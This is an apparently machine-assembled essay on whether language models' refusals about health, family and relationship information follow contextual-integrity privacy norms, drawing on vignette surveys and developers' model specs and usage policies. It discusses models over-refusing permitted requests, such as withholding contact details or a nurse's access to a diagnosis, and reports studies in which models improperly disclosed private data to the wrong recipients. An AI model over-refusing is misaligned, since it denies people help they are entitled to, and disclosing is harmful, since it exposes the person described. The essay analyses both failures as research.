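# Do language models' refusals about personal information follow privacy norms?

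## What would it mean for a refusal to follow a privacy norm?

Someone who types "Does Anna have cancer?" into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may get an answer, a refusal or a made-up detail. Developers train large language models, the systems behind these assistants, to decline certain requests, and the models sometimes decline questions about people's health, families and relationships. A model could refuse the question about Anna because answering might violate her privacy or because the question contains the word "cancer", and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single reply.

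Revealing the same diagnosis may or may not wrong Anna, depending on circumstances that the question almost entirely leaves out. A nurse on her ward may need to know it before giving her a drug, but most people would want the hospital to withhold it from an employer deciding whom to promote. Anna may be a private citizen, or a minister who announced her diagnosis on television. Whoever holds the answer may have learned it from that broadcast, from Anna in confidence, or from a misdelivered letter. She may have asked her doctor to keep her sister informed, or to tell no one.

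### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy around differences like these. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that the leading theories dealt poorly with surveillance in public places, and proposed tying privacy to the norms of particular social settings. The article described two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what sort of information people may reveal in a setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may travel.

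Nissenbaum's later book, *Privacy in Context* (2010), states these norms in a single form. Each norm governs a kind of information flow, in which one actor passes information to another, each acting in a certain role. A flow has five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the information type and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed. When an oncologist tells a ward nurse in professional confidence that Anna has cancer, the oncologist is the sender, the nurse the recipient, Anna the subject, a diagnosis the information type and professional confidence the transmission principle. If the oncologist tells a journalist instead, the flow is different, and the norms of medicine forbid it. Roles matter more than individuals, so the same nurse, attending a dinner party as a neighbour, is not entitled to know what is in Anna's chart.

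Of the five features, the transmission principle is the least familiar. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate. Consent is the best-known example, but information also passes in confidence, for money, in return for other information, or because the law requires it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, cites a US health rule under which patients need their psychiatrist's approval to see their own psychotherapy notes, even though they are both the subject and the recipient of the information. The 2019 article also reports growing sympathy for a sixth feature that the computer scientist Anupam Datta had urged, namely how the recipient will use the information.

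Privacy on this account means that information flows appropriately, in keeping with the privacy norms of the setting. These norms are the shared expectations about which flows are acceptable there. Nissenbaum does not presume that information should be withheld. Tenants give landlords details of their finances, and citizens report their earnings to the tax authority, without giving up any privacy, because those flows are expected. By the same reasoning, keeping the diagnosis from the ward nurse does nothing for Anna's privacy and may harm her.

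Older accounts of privacy imply simpler rules for a model. If privacy is secrecy, or a limit on other people's access to a person, as Ruth Gavison held, then the model protects Anna by telling nobody anything about her. If privacy is control over information about oneself, as Charles Fried held, then the model should answer when Anna consents and otherwise stay silent. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* presents both definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry traces the control view to an 1890 essay by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who worried about photography and the popular press. The control view explains a good deal, but doctors must report certain infectious diseases to health officials whatever the patient prefers, and few people think this violates medical privacy. Nissenbaum treats control by the subject as one transmission principle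 among many.

Lawmakers have often preferred to list sensitive types of data. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, a provision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other matters, with ten exceptions. These depend on such things as explicit consent, whether the person has manifestly made the information public, and medical need, provided that whoever handles the data is bound by professional secrecy. The rules therefore also depend on who receives the data and on what terms. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this approach a dead end because the categories have no coherent theory behind them, and because ordinary data now support so many inferences about sensitive matters that nearly all personal data could qualify. Solove would regulate by harm and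 risk, which differs from Nissenbaum's remedy, but both deny that anyone can judge a disclosure from the data alone.

A refusal that follows a privacy norm can still be wrong. Nissenbaum concedes that an entrenched norm may simply serve the interests of powerful people, and she offers a separate procedure for judging whether it should be kept.

### Where the model stands in the flow

To apply the five features to a language model one has to know what position it occupies, and this varies.

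| Situation | Sender | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about a named person, and the model answers from its training or a web search | The model, and the company that runs it | The user | The named person |
| An assistant holds its user's files or memories of past chats, and deals with others | The assistant, acting for its user | A colleague, a shop, another program | The user, or people who appear in the files |
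| A user tells the model about someone else | The user | The model, and the company that runs it | The person whom the user describes |

When a user asks about a named person, the model usually knows nothing about the recipient beyond what the user types, and anyone can type "I'm her nurse". The fact itself reached the model from a web page, through an earlier flow that had its own terms. The page is public, but that does not settle whether the model may repeat what is on it. Nissenbaum makes this point about court records, which anyone could once read on paper at the courthouse. Putting the same records online changes who receives them and under what conditions.

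An assistant that holds files is often better placed to follow a privacy norm, since it may be able to see whom it is writing to. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, compare four requests for a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. In the first, another shopper asks for it during a discussion of laptops. In the second, the shopper works for a courier firm but is there to talk about laptops. In the third, the buyer has paid for a delivery and the retailer's marketing team asks for the address. In the fourth, the delivery team asks for it. Only the delivery team should get the address. The marketing team's request is the hardest to refuse because a real delivery requires the address, even though the wrong team is asking for it.

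When a user tells the model about someone else, the information flow has happened before the model replies. "My sister Anna has cancer, how do I tell our parents?" gives the model a diagnosis, and advice about that conversation tells the user nothing new about Anna. A refusal cannot undo the disclosure. The system could still store the diagnosis, pass it to someone else later, or infer something about Anna that the user had not been told and share it with her. In the last two cases, the model is a sender.

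### Refusals, gaps and inventions

Instead of answering correctly, a model may refuse, abstain or confabulate. In a policy refusal, the model declines because it treats the request as one it should not fulfil, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, it may reply that it does not share people's medical information. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of behaviour by giving models requests to disclose a third party's confidential information, which they should decline while still carrying out ordinary messaging tasks. In an abstention, the model declines because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, and may reply that it can find nothing reliable about Anna's health. In a confabulation, which many writers call a hallucination, the model states an invented detail as fact, such as that Anna had treatment for breast cancer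 in 2019, when nothing in its training or search results supports this.

A policy refusal and an abstention can be hard to tell apart in practice, because "I can't help with that" fits either. The choice between them can also reveal information. Suppose a hospital's assistant says "I have no record of that" about healthy patients and "I can't discuss that" about ill ones. An employer who asks about Anna and gets the second reply learns that she is ill, which the refusal was meant to withhold. A policy refusal therefore has to be the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

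Two further terms describe mismatches between a response and the relevant norm. An over-refusal is a refusal to do something the norm allows, and an improper disclosure is the sharing of information that the norm requires to be withheld. Ebead and colleagues give an example of each, using the same data. A student on an online course is due a refund, which requires the student's bank details. An assistant would be over-refusing if it withheld them from the billing employee processing the refund, and would be making an improper disclosure if it gave them to a fellow student who asked.

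Some replies fall outside all of these. In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) asked models to rate how acceptable various information flows were. The models sometimes asked for more context, said that an AI model could not give an opinion, or wrote nonsense. The researchers removed all three kinds of reply before their analysis, which made sense for a study of ratings, but a study of refusals should treat requests for context as a separate category. If the model cannot tell who is asking about Anna or why, "What is your connection to her?" may be closer to the norm than an answer or a refusal, at least where someone can check what the user says.

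### Two hypotheses

A model's refusals follow a privacy norm if its responses change in the direction the norm requires when a feature relevant to the norm changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The rival hypothesis is that refusals depend only on the topic or data type, so that a model refuses a health question just because it is about health. A cruder version is that certain words trigger the refusal.

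Suppose a hospital assistant can read Anna's record, and her employer asks it whether she has cancer. Both hypotheses predict that it will refuse, but they make different predictions when the case changes.

| Change to the case | If refusals follow the norm | If refusals follow the topic |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse who is treating Anna asks instead | The assistant answers | It still refuses |
| Anna's sister asks, and Anna has told the hospital to keep her informed | The assistant answers | It still refuses |
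| The employer asks why Anna sees an oncologist, and never says "cancer" | It still refuses | It refuses if it tracks the data type, and may answer if it tracks the word |
| A former partner whom Anna fears asks what time her appointment ends | It refuses | It answers, since a time of day sounds harmless |

Information type is one of the five features, so a model that reacts only to topic will often agree with the norm. For example, strangers usually should not learn a private person's diagnosis, and a model that refuses every medical question gets those cases right. Such agreement doesn't show whether the model is following the norm or reacting only to topic. Cases that can show this either hold the type of information fixed and vary the recipient, the subject or the terms, or put a harmless-sounding detail into a flow that the norm forbids.

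Researchers who study models can unintentionally adopt the topic view. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that used contextual integrity to evaluate language models, and judged that only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The rest measured leaks of sensitive data, the sharing of more than a task needed, or breaches of legal rules. A model could do well on a test for leaks of sensitive data by reacting to data types, and the test would need to rule this out to show that the model follows privacy norms.

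To follow a privacy norm, a model's refusals must also stay consistent when a request is reworded, which is a hard requirement to meet. In a 2024 study, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu asked seven models to rate the same information flows in up to eleven phrasings. The ratings varied significantly across phrasings for every model except GPT-4o mini. Those models are now old, and the study measured ratings rather than refusals, but the result shows why one reply to one phrasing is weak evidence of what a model is responding to.

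The truth may well lie between the hypotheses. Ebead and colleagues had language models play two people in conversation, one of whom held a bank account number, home address or national identity number that the other wanted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played both parts, the holder always withheld the information when nothing called for it and the asker had no relevant role, and always shared it when the asker was the rightful recipient. A model that reacted only to the type of data could not produce that pattern. But holders shared the information more often with the wrong person when a real process needed it than with someone who held a suitable job elsewhere when nothing called for it. They seem to have responded to the need and given too little weight to who was asking. This result applies only loosely to an assistant's refusals, because the models were playing people and the groups of scenarios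 differed in more than one detail.

Whether a model follows a norm, in the sense that matters to Anna, depends on what the model does, so it is also not enough for it to represent the right features internally. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) examined the numerical activity inside several models and found that information type, recipient and transmission principle each had a separate direction in that activity. The same models still disclosed private information where people would have held it back.

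All of this assumes that there is a norm to follow. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people often disagree about what violates privacy. Surveys can show where they agree. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that laws and users' reported preferences may not match a society's norms. Nissenbaum expected explicit norms to cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life, and some flows are too new for any norm to cover. For example, a machine that will tell any stranger what the web contains about a private person has no close precedent. Where no norm has settled, neither an answer nor a refusal is evidence of whether a model follows one.

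## What do people consider acceptable to share about health, family and relationships?

A refusal to discuss Anna's cancer can follow a privacy norm only if such a norm exists, and researchers mostly look for these norms by asking people. They describe specific situations and vary the details, because answers to general questions are hard to interpret. If a survey asks whether health information is private, one respondent may picture an insurance company and another a sister, and their answers won't show whom they had in mind.

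### How a vignette survey works

In a factorial vignette survey, respondents rate many short descriptions built from one template. The researcher writes a sentence with blanks for details such as the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle, and lists possible values for each blank. A computer then fills the blanks at random, so no recipient tends to appear with a particular information type or transmission principle. If vignettes with one recipient get lower average ratings than vignettes with another, the difference is due to the recipient, apart from some chance variation.

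Suppose the vignettes describe a hospital sharing Anna's diagnosis with either the nurse treating her or her employer, with or without her agreement. Respondents rate each vignette from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable), and the average ratings are as follows.

| Recipient | Anna agreed | The hospital did not ask Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Her nurse | 90 | 70 |
| Her employer | 40 | 20 |

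Replacing the nurse with the employer costs 50 points in either column, and leaving out Anna's agreement costs 20 points in either row. Regression, a statistical method that fits one formula to all the ratings at once, would give

rating = 90 − 50 × (employer) − 20 × (not asked),

where each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. In this invented case the recipient matters more than the terms. If people thought it especially bad to tell the employer behind Anna's back, and rated that vignette 5 instead of 20, the formula would need a further term that takes off another 15 points when both brackets equal 1. Statisticians call this an interaction. A formula without interactions captures only main effects, meaning the effect of each feature averaged over all the others.

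Real surveys have many more combinations. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) covered 3,840 information flows from household devices, after its researchers removed absurd ones such as a refrigerator transmitting its owner's heart rate. They asked about flows without conditions first, so that the conditions would not influence those answers. No one can rate thousands of vignettes, so each respondent rates a few dozen at most and the researchers pool the results. In a survey about mobile phones that Martin helped run four times in 2013 and 2014, 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes, about 40 each.

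Some researchers simply average people's ratings. For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019), 195 parents rated flows of information from children's internet-connected toys. The researchers could then average the ratings for, for example, every flow in which the manufacturer received the data on condition of deleting it, and compare that average with those for other recipients and conditions.

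### Sensitive information and public information

Surveys have long asked people how sensitive they find various types of data. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) tested whether such ratings still apply once people know the circumstances. They repeated key parts of the older surveys, then asked 569 respondents to rate how well a series of vignettes met their privacy expectations. The vignettes varied who received the data and what the recipient did with it, and ratings for "sensitive" information depended heavily on both. A model that refused every question about a sensitive type of data would not reflect the distinctions these respondents made.

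The same study tested the privacy scholar Alan Westin's popular division of the public into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned, which suggests that privacy norms are largely a matter of personal taste. Martin and Nissenbaum found that these categories mattered little compared with who received the information and how it was used. Even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes, on average, as falling short of their expectations, and people in all three groups largely agreed on what counted as a violation. This agreement gives some support to holding a model to a shared norm, although the vignettes concerned consumer data and did not ask about gossip between relatives.

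Ratings of data types can still show what people would mind losing control of. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to class 14 types of information as highly sensitive, sensitive or not sensitive. Social Security numbers, health, a person's location over time and the content of calls and text messages ranked highest. Conversations with chatbots ranked somewhat lower, though 82% of respondents still called them sensitive or highly sensitive. Religious and political views ranked lower still. European data protection law gives those views the same special status as health, so even people who want a list of sensitive topics would have to choose between the law's list and one based on these ratings.

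The opposite shortcut is to let a chat assistant repeat whatever is already public. In a second project, *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum tested the assumption that public information is acceptable to share. They summarise the project in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The vignettes used facts that American government records often contain: voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. They varied the subject, the recipient (such as a bank, an employer or a friend) and the immediate source, which could be the person concerned, a government record or a data broker (a company that trades in personal information).

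Respondents considered marital status easy to find out but still judged it wrong to look it up in some circumstances. They found it unacceptable in every vignette to get the information from a data broker, even though they knew the same facts were in public records. People under 35 were more critical than older respondents of using brokers and online government records instead of asking the person directly, which is some evidence against the idea that young people no longer care about privacy.

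These answers count against the rule that a model may repeat anything public. An assistant that looks up Anna's divorce resembles a broker in that it is neither Anna nor the court that keeps the record. But the parallel is loose, because respondents may dislike brokers for selling the information, and the study did not ask about chat assistants. Martin and Nissenbaum recommend something between open and closed records, such as checking a person's role or identity before granting access, or limiting access to certain purposes. This would be fairly easy to do on a court's website but much harder in a chat assistant that has only the user's typed messages to go on.

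### Telling people yourself and passing it on

Zhang, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2022), in *Stop the Spread*, studied proof of vaccination against COVID-19, which people suddenly had to show to strangers. In July 2021 they recruited a sample of Americans matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 890 people. In some vignettes, people showed their own certificate, for example to enter a venue. In others, whoever had seen the certificate shared the information with someone else. Respondents rated each vignette on a five-point scale.

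Acceptance depended on all five features of the flow. Respondents also judged the first disclosure very differently from passing the information on, which most found unacceptable unless the recipient was a public health agency. In their view, telling one party about your health does not make the information available for general use. A model that has received information about Anna's illness from a web page or from her sister would be passing it on if it repeated it to another user. But a rule against ever repeating health information would have blocked disclosure to a public health agency, the one onward flow that respondents broadly accepted.

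For *Privacy as a Planned Behavior*, Mehdy, Ekstrand and colleagues (2021) surveyed 401 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each person eight of 48 scenarios about health, money or a relationship. In one, a doctor calls with a positive lab test result, and a friend suggests talking to a family member. In another, a relative suggests asking strangers on an online forum. Participants said whether they would share the news.

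The recipient mattered more than the topic. Compared with telling people online, the estimated odds of sharing were 16.6% higher for a family member and 12.9% higher for a friend, with no reliable difference for a colleague. Compared with news about a relationship, the odds were 5.1% higher for health and 3.1% lower for money. People were most willing to share health news, even though health usually ranks among the most sensitive topics. This is probably because the scenarios presented sharing as a way to get help.

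Mehdy and colleagues also asked whether friends and relatives would share in the same situation and whether they would approve, which is closer to a question about norms. Answers varied nearly as much by topic as by recipient. Family was the most approved recipient and colleagues the least, with a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of answers). Health was the most approved topic and money the least, with a gap of about 0.33.

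All of these scenarios were about people sharing their own news. The vaccination survey suggests that people are stricter about whether someone else, such as Anna's sister, may repeat it. On family life, the marital-status vignettes in the public-records study come closest to what a user might ask a model about someone else.

Interviews can reveal distinctions that the survey templates leave out. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a study in which Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 American high-school students about the software their schools use. The students were generally happy for their parents to see their school data, often more so than for teachers or administrators, and were much more worried about other students seeing it. In another study from the same symposium, seven college athletes were more uneasy about sharing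 data on injuries than on sleep or nutrition. These samples are tiny, but they show that both the recipient and the topic affect how comfortable people are sharing information among people who know each other.

### Why did the recipient hardly matter to ChatGPT users?

The survey of ChatGPT users also included a vignette experiment, and its results seem to fit poorly with contextual integrity. Each vignette described someone sharing the respondent's own ChatGPT conversations, with seven details chosen at random: the kind of organisation that received the conversations, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had consented or known, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying information had been removed first. Each of the 300 respondents rated 30 vignettes for concern and, separately, for appropriateness on a 100-point scale, which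 produced 9,000 appropriateness ratings.

Tran and colleagues then estimated how much each detail changed the appropriateness rating. The table gives their estimates for the three safeguards and some of the other details.

| Change to the vignette | Change in rating (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| User did not know of the collection, instead of giving consent beforehand | −4.2 | Yes |
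| Identifying information stays in | −2.0 | Yes |
| Conversations are not anonymous | −1.4 | Yes |
| Recipient is a big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 | No |
| Recipient is an insurance company instead of a hospital | +0.3 | No |
| Only conversations about social life and relationships, instead of all | −1.5 | No |
| Only conversations about health, instead of all | −0.4 | No |

On these figures, people find it equally acceptable or unacceptable for a hospital or an insurer to get their conversations about their health. Yet the distinction between medical and commercial recipients is a standard example of a privacy norm. Tran and colleagues conclude that users apply the same baseline expectations to all chatbot data and care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives it.

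Consent, at least, is a transmission principle, so the theory can account for its effect, but the effect is small. Respondents disapproved of nearly all the vignettes, and the average rating was 37.6. The predicted rating for the researchers' baseline case was 41, still on the disapproving side of the scale, when the recipient was a hospital, consent was given, and the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying information. Without consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information, it would fall to about 34.

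Respondents seem to have objected to secrecy, and their ratings show little sign that they valued a right to refuse. Vignettes in which the user had only been told about the collection scored within half a point of those in which the user had consented in advance. Scores dropped when the user did not know about the collection.

One possible explanation for why the recipient mattered so little is that people have no settled norms for chat logs yet. Tran and colleagues suggest that users judge a new technology by principles they already know, such as asking permission and removing names. That would fit Nissenbaum's view that some information flows are too new to have norms. But it doesn't explain why respondents ignored the difference between a hospital's purposes and an advertiser's, which they also already knew.

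The choice of recipients may partly explain this. All seven were institutions: a technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, two kinds of university researcher and a charity. *The privacy paradox II* (Wittes and Kohse, 2017) revisits an argument that people may care more about keeping sensitive information from neighbours, friends, parents or teachers than from remote companies. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about leaving a marriage may care little which of two organisations finds out, but care very much whether their husband does. The high-school students' worries about their classmates are consistent with this argument. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents in the vaccination survey made an exception for public health agencies, which are also institutions.

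Every vignette also described the same basic breach, a private conversation passed to a third party. If the main norm is that chat logs should stay where they are, changing the recipient makes the sharing little more acceptable. The vaccination survey's findings about passing information on support this interpretation, which would explain why the ratings were low and differed little.

The analysis may have hidden part of the effect. Apart from a few tests involving respondents' general attitudes, the researchers looked only at main effects, which can vanish even when the recipient matters enormously. Suppose people rate how acceptable it is for a nurse or a payroll clerk to learn someone's diagnosis or salary. They give 90 points to the nurse learning the diagnosis and to the clerk learning the salary, and 10 points to the other two combinations. Both recipients then average 50, and so do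 both topics. An analysis of main effects would show no influence of recipient or topic, although the two together determine every rating.

The ChatGPT vignettes were open to this problem. A vignette might have a hospital receiving conversations about jobs to personalise advertising, and only one in 40 hospital vignettes would have combined conversations about health with the purpose of assessing mental health. Under Nissenbaum's theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on whether its features suit one another, and randomly combined features mostly don't. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could not isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives.

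Most of the result is probably explained by two features of the survey: every vignette described a breach, and the averages included vignettes whose details didn't fit together. Only another survey could confirm this, by including recipients the respondent knows and testing plausible combinations of recipient, topic and purpose. The existing survey does show that, averaged over the other details, no recipient was much more or less acceptable than a hospital. The margins of error allow a difference of two or three points, but not ten. The survey has little bearing on whether a model should answer a stranger's question about Anna, because respondents were judging what organisations do with the respondents' own chats.

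### Opinions as a yardstick

Researchers have given similar vignettes to language models to compare their answers with people's, so the reliability of the human ratings matters. In the ChatGPT survey, the ratings had a standard deviation of 31 points, but no feature moved the average by more than about four. Most of the spread must have come from differences between respondents, combinations of features that the analysis did not cover, or careless answers. An average of 50 may mean that everyone has mixed feelings, or that half the respondents approve and half strongly object. When opinion is split that way, many people would agree with a model that refuses and many with one that answers, so neither clearly breaks a norm.

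Norms also differ between countries and change over time. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of pandemic apps by Utz and colleagues, in which Chinese respondents were more accepting than Germans or Americans of digital health certificates and of sending unique identity numbers to government servers. They also cite Gerdon and colleagues, who surveyed Germans before the pandemic and again after it began, and found that sharing health data with a public agency went from the least acceptable option to an acceptable one. An evaluation based on 2019 norms might therefore have penalized a model for a disclosure that most Germans accepted a year later. The larger surveys of Americans described here also don't show what people elsewhere would accept, though the same assistant may answer users in dozens of countries.

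People's behaviour does not always match what they say about privacy. In the ChatGPT survey, 47% of respondents had used the chatbot for health advice, 35% for personal finances and 21% to discuss personal relationships, though on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Sceptics take such behaviour as proof that people do not mind. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that behaviour depends on circumstances that general survey questions leave out. Their reply is at least partly convincing here, because someone can consistently want to ask a chatbot about a rash and object to an insurer reading the conversation, which is a different information flow.

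Answers to vignettes do not necessarily predict behaviour. Mehdy and colleagues measured what people intended to do in imaginary situations, and concede that actual choices also depend on default settings and on how a website words the question. They argue that intentions may therefore reflect people's preferences more accurately than actual choices do. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find norms, since people can sincerely hold a norm and still break it.

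Behaviour and approval can also influence each other. In an experiment with 746 people, Rader's *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (2023) found that participants' beliefs about what others do and think influenced their choices about using devices that could reveal sensitive information. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately reject a practice but go along with it because they assume that others approve. In a survey, such a practice could look like a norm. Chanenson and Chetty faced a related difficulty because their students had to use the school software whatever they thought of it. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider note that some of the students' apparent acceptance may have been mere compliance.

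Vignettes are also poor at showing which trade-offs people would accept. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examines how many innocent travellers the public would let a screening system flag by mistake. It rejects a conventional vignette survey because five-point scales are too coarse and the trade-off is hard to make vivid in a vignette. Some of the hardest questions about health involve similar trade-offs. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has an infectious disease may have to choose between keeping the patient's confidence and protecting someone the patient may have exposed. People's ratings of "sharing a diagnosis with a partner" from one to five reveal little about when they would put that person's safety first.

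Even a perfect survey would only establish what most people think. If a large majority in a town believed that parents have a right to know if their adult child is gay, a model that told parents about their child would be following the local norm, but could do the child serious harm. Zhang and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, distinguish what people accept from what is justified. They report people's judgements of appropriateness, and say that a full ethical analysis would need a philosophical comparison of the old norm with the new flow of information.

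## What do developers tell their models to refuse, and how is it trained?

Developers have to decide what their models may say about people before public norms have settled. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave. These and other large developers also publish usage policies that customers must follow, so someone who uses ChatGPT to compile a file on a former partner can lose their account even if the model helped.

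### OpenAI's privacy rule

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which it revises often, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even if they are already online. Public figures are a partial exception because the model should provide facts about them that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A user in Toronto can therefore get the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. When the model supplies personal data, it should cite a source where possible, which also helps the user catch made-up details.

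The rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither a business that builds on the model nor a user can switch it off. OpenAI says that whether information is private or sensitive "depends in part on context". But the Spec also classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, alongside recipes for illegal drugs. The model may not produce restricted content in any context or for any purpose, unless the user supplied the material. Context can therefore help to decide whether Anna's diagnosis is sensitive, but once the model has classed it that way, a good reason for asking makes no difference. Read literally, this would stop a hospital's assistant from telling Anna's nurse about the diagnosis. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend that. The sensible conclusion is that the diagnosis isn't private from her nurse, but the rule leaves the model to infer this.

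In its examples about personal information, OpenAI marks five replies as violations, and four of them are refusals. One withholds the phone number of a mayor's office, and another withholds a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas. In a third example, a user who hopes to propose a partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, Social Security numbers and card details of everyone at a company. OpenAI marks both scraping the data and flatly refusing as violations. The model should instead withhold the private details and suggest another way to make contact. OpenAI evidently worries about over-refusal as well as disclosure. However, all the examples concern contact details or identifiers. None involves an illness, a marriage or anyone's sexual orientation, and the right reply never depends on who is asking.

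The fourth kind of refusal that OpenAI counts as a violation is refusing to work with personal data the user already has. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that reformatting text adds little risk when the user already holds it. The model must not add private information or follow a link to fetch restricted material. The Spec therefore treats a phone number differently depending on how it reached the conversation, which a rule based only on data types could not do. OpenAI's reasoning understates the risk, because a searchable spreadsheet makes it easier to pester everyone in the directory, much as putting court records online changed who could use them. OpenAI leaves this kind of misuse to other safeguards, such as monitoring, because the model "will often not have sufficient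 context" to judge.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said it wanted models to exercise good judgement where their instructions give no explicit answer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision added a subsection on considering context carefully and a default of following relevant social norms. The subsection covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what people want, which mainly helps the model understand its user, who may want something that Anna would object to. The default on social norms is closer to contextual integrity.

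The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar overall. He noticed that the new version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it describes the purpose of root-level rules. He thought this was worse because it came with less emphasis on preventing physical harm. He also reported that the new guidance on context warns against giving away private information.

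### What the other developers' rules mention

Anthropic's main document is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The constitution has no detailed rule about personal information, but it includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in a long, unranked list of values for Claude to weigh, along with education and access to information. Its general advice on harm covers whether anyone consented, whether the information is freely available, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Claude may also give more latitude to someone who is probably a doctor, but should bear in mind that people can pose as doctors.

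The usage policies are shorter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits sharing personal information without consent in breach of privacy law, and collecting information such as health data or non-public contact details without permission. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 prohibits using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and tracking people without their consent. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models, from April 2025, forbids using private or sensitive information, including identity, health and demographic details, unless the customer has a legal right to do so. xAI's policy of January 2025 forbids violating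 a person's privacy.

The table shows which of the five features of an information flow each document takes into account.

| Document | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (October 2025) | Partly: separate rule for data the user supplies | No | Public figures, businesses | Private or sensitive | Partly: whether generally public |
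| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | No | Only employers and schools, on emotions | No | Private, sensitive, biometric | Authorization, consent |
| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | No | Evidence of the user's role | Vulnerable people | No list | Consent, free availability |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | No | No | No | Health, biometrics, contact details | Consent, permission |
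| Google, prohibited uses (December 2024) | No | No | No | Personal data, biometrics | Legally required consent |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy (April 2025) | No | No | No | Identity, health, demographics | Legal right |
| xAI, acceptable use (January 2025) | No | No | No | No | No |

Only two of the seven documents take the recipient into account, although the recipient made a large difference in most of the surveys of human opinion. One clause in OpenAI's usage policies shows how a rule about recipients could specify a setting and the purposes that are acceptable there. It prohibits customers from inferring people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The clause closely follows a prohibition in the EU's AI Act, so the rule probably came from lawmakers.

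A public chat assistant cannot check who is typing, which gives developers a practical reason to leave the recipient out. OpenAI cites this problem in the 2025 Spec as a reason for barring political persuasion aimed at a particular person. If the model complied whenever users said they were the target, anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. If a thousand people ask for Anna's home address, most may be old friends or delivery drivers, but the harm from one violent former partner could outweigh the convenience to the rest. Refusing everyone could then be the best policy, even though a few refusals would break the norm that applied to the person asking. The same reasoning gives a different result inside a hospital,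 where staff have logged in and nearly everyone who asks is entitled to know.

### Health, photographs and relatives

OpenAI's distinction between public figures and everyone else settles some questions about health. If Anna is a minister who announced her cancer on television, the diagnosis is generally public and repeating it is unlikely to hurt her. If she is a private citizen whose cousin mentioned it on an open web page, the model should decline to repeat it. This agrees with the survey respondents who thought it wrong to look up some facts already in public records. The distinction is less helpful for someone who has been briefly in the news, or for a politician's secret illness, which might be of interest to voters but is not generally public.

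OpenAI's clearest restriction relating to sexuality is in its usage policies, which forbid classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". That phrase presumably covers sexual orientation. Someone who pastes in a colleague's messages and asks whether the colleague is gay would be asking for such an inference. The exception for text that the user supplies would not allow it, because that exception does not permit the model to infer missing details.

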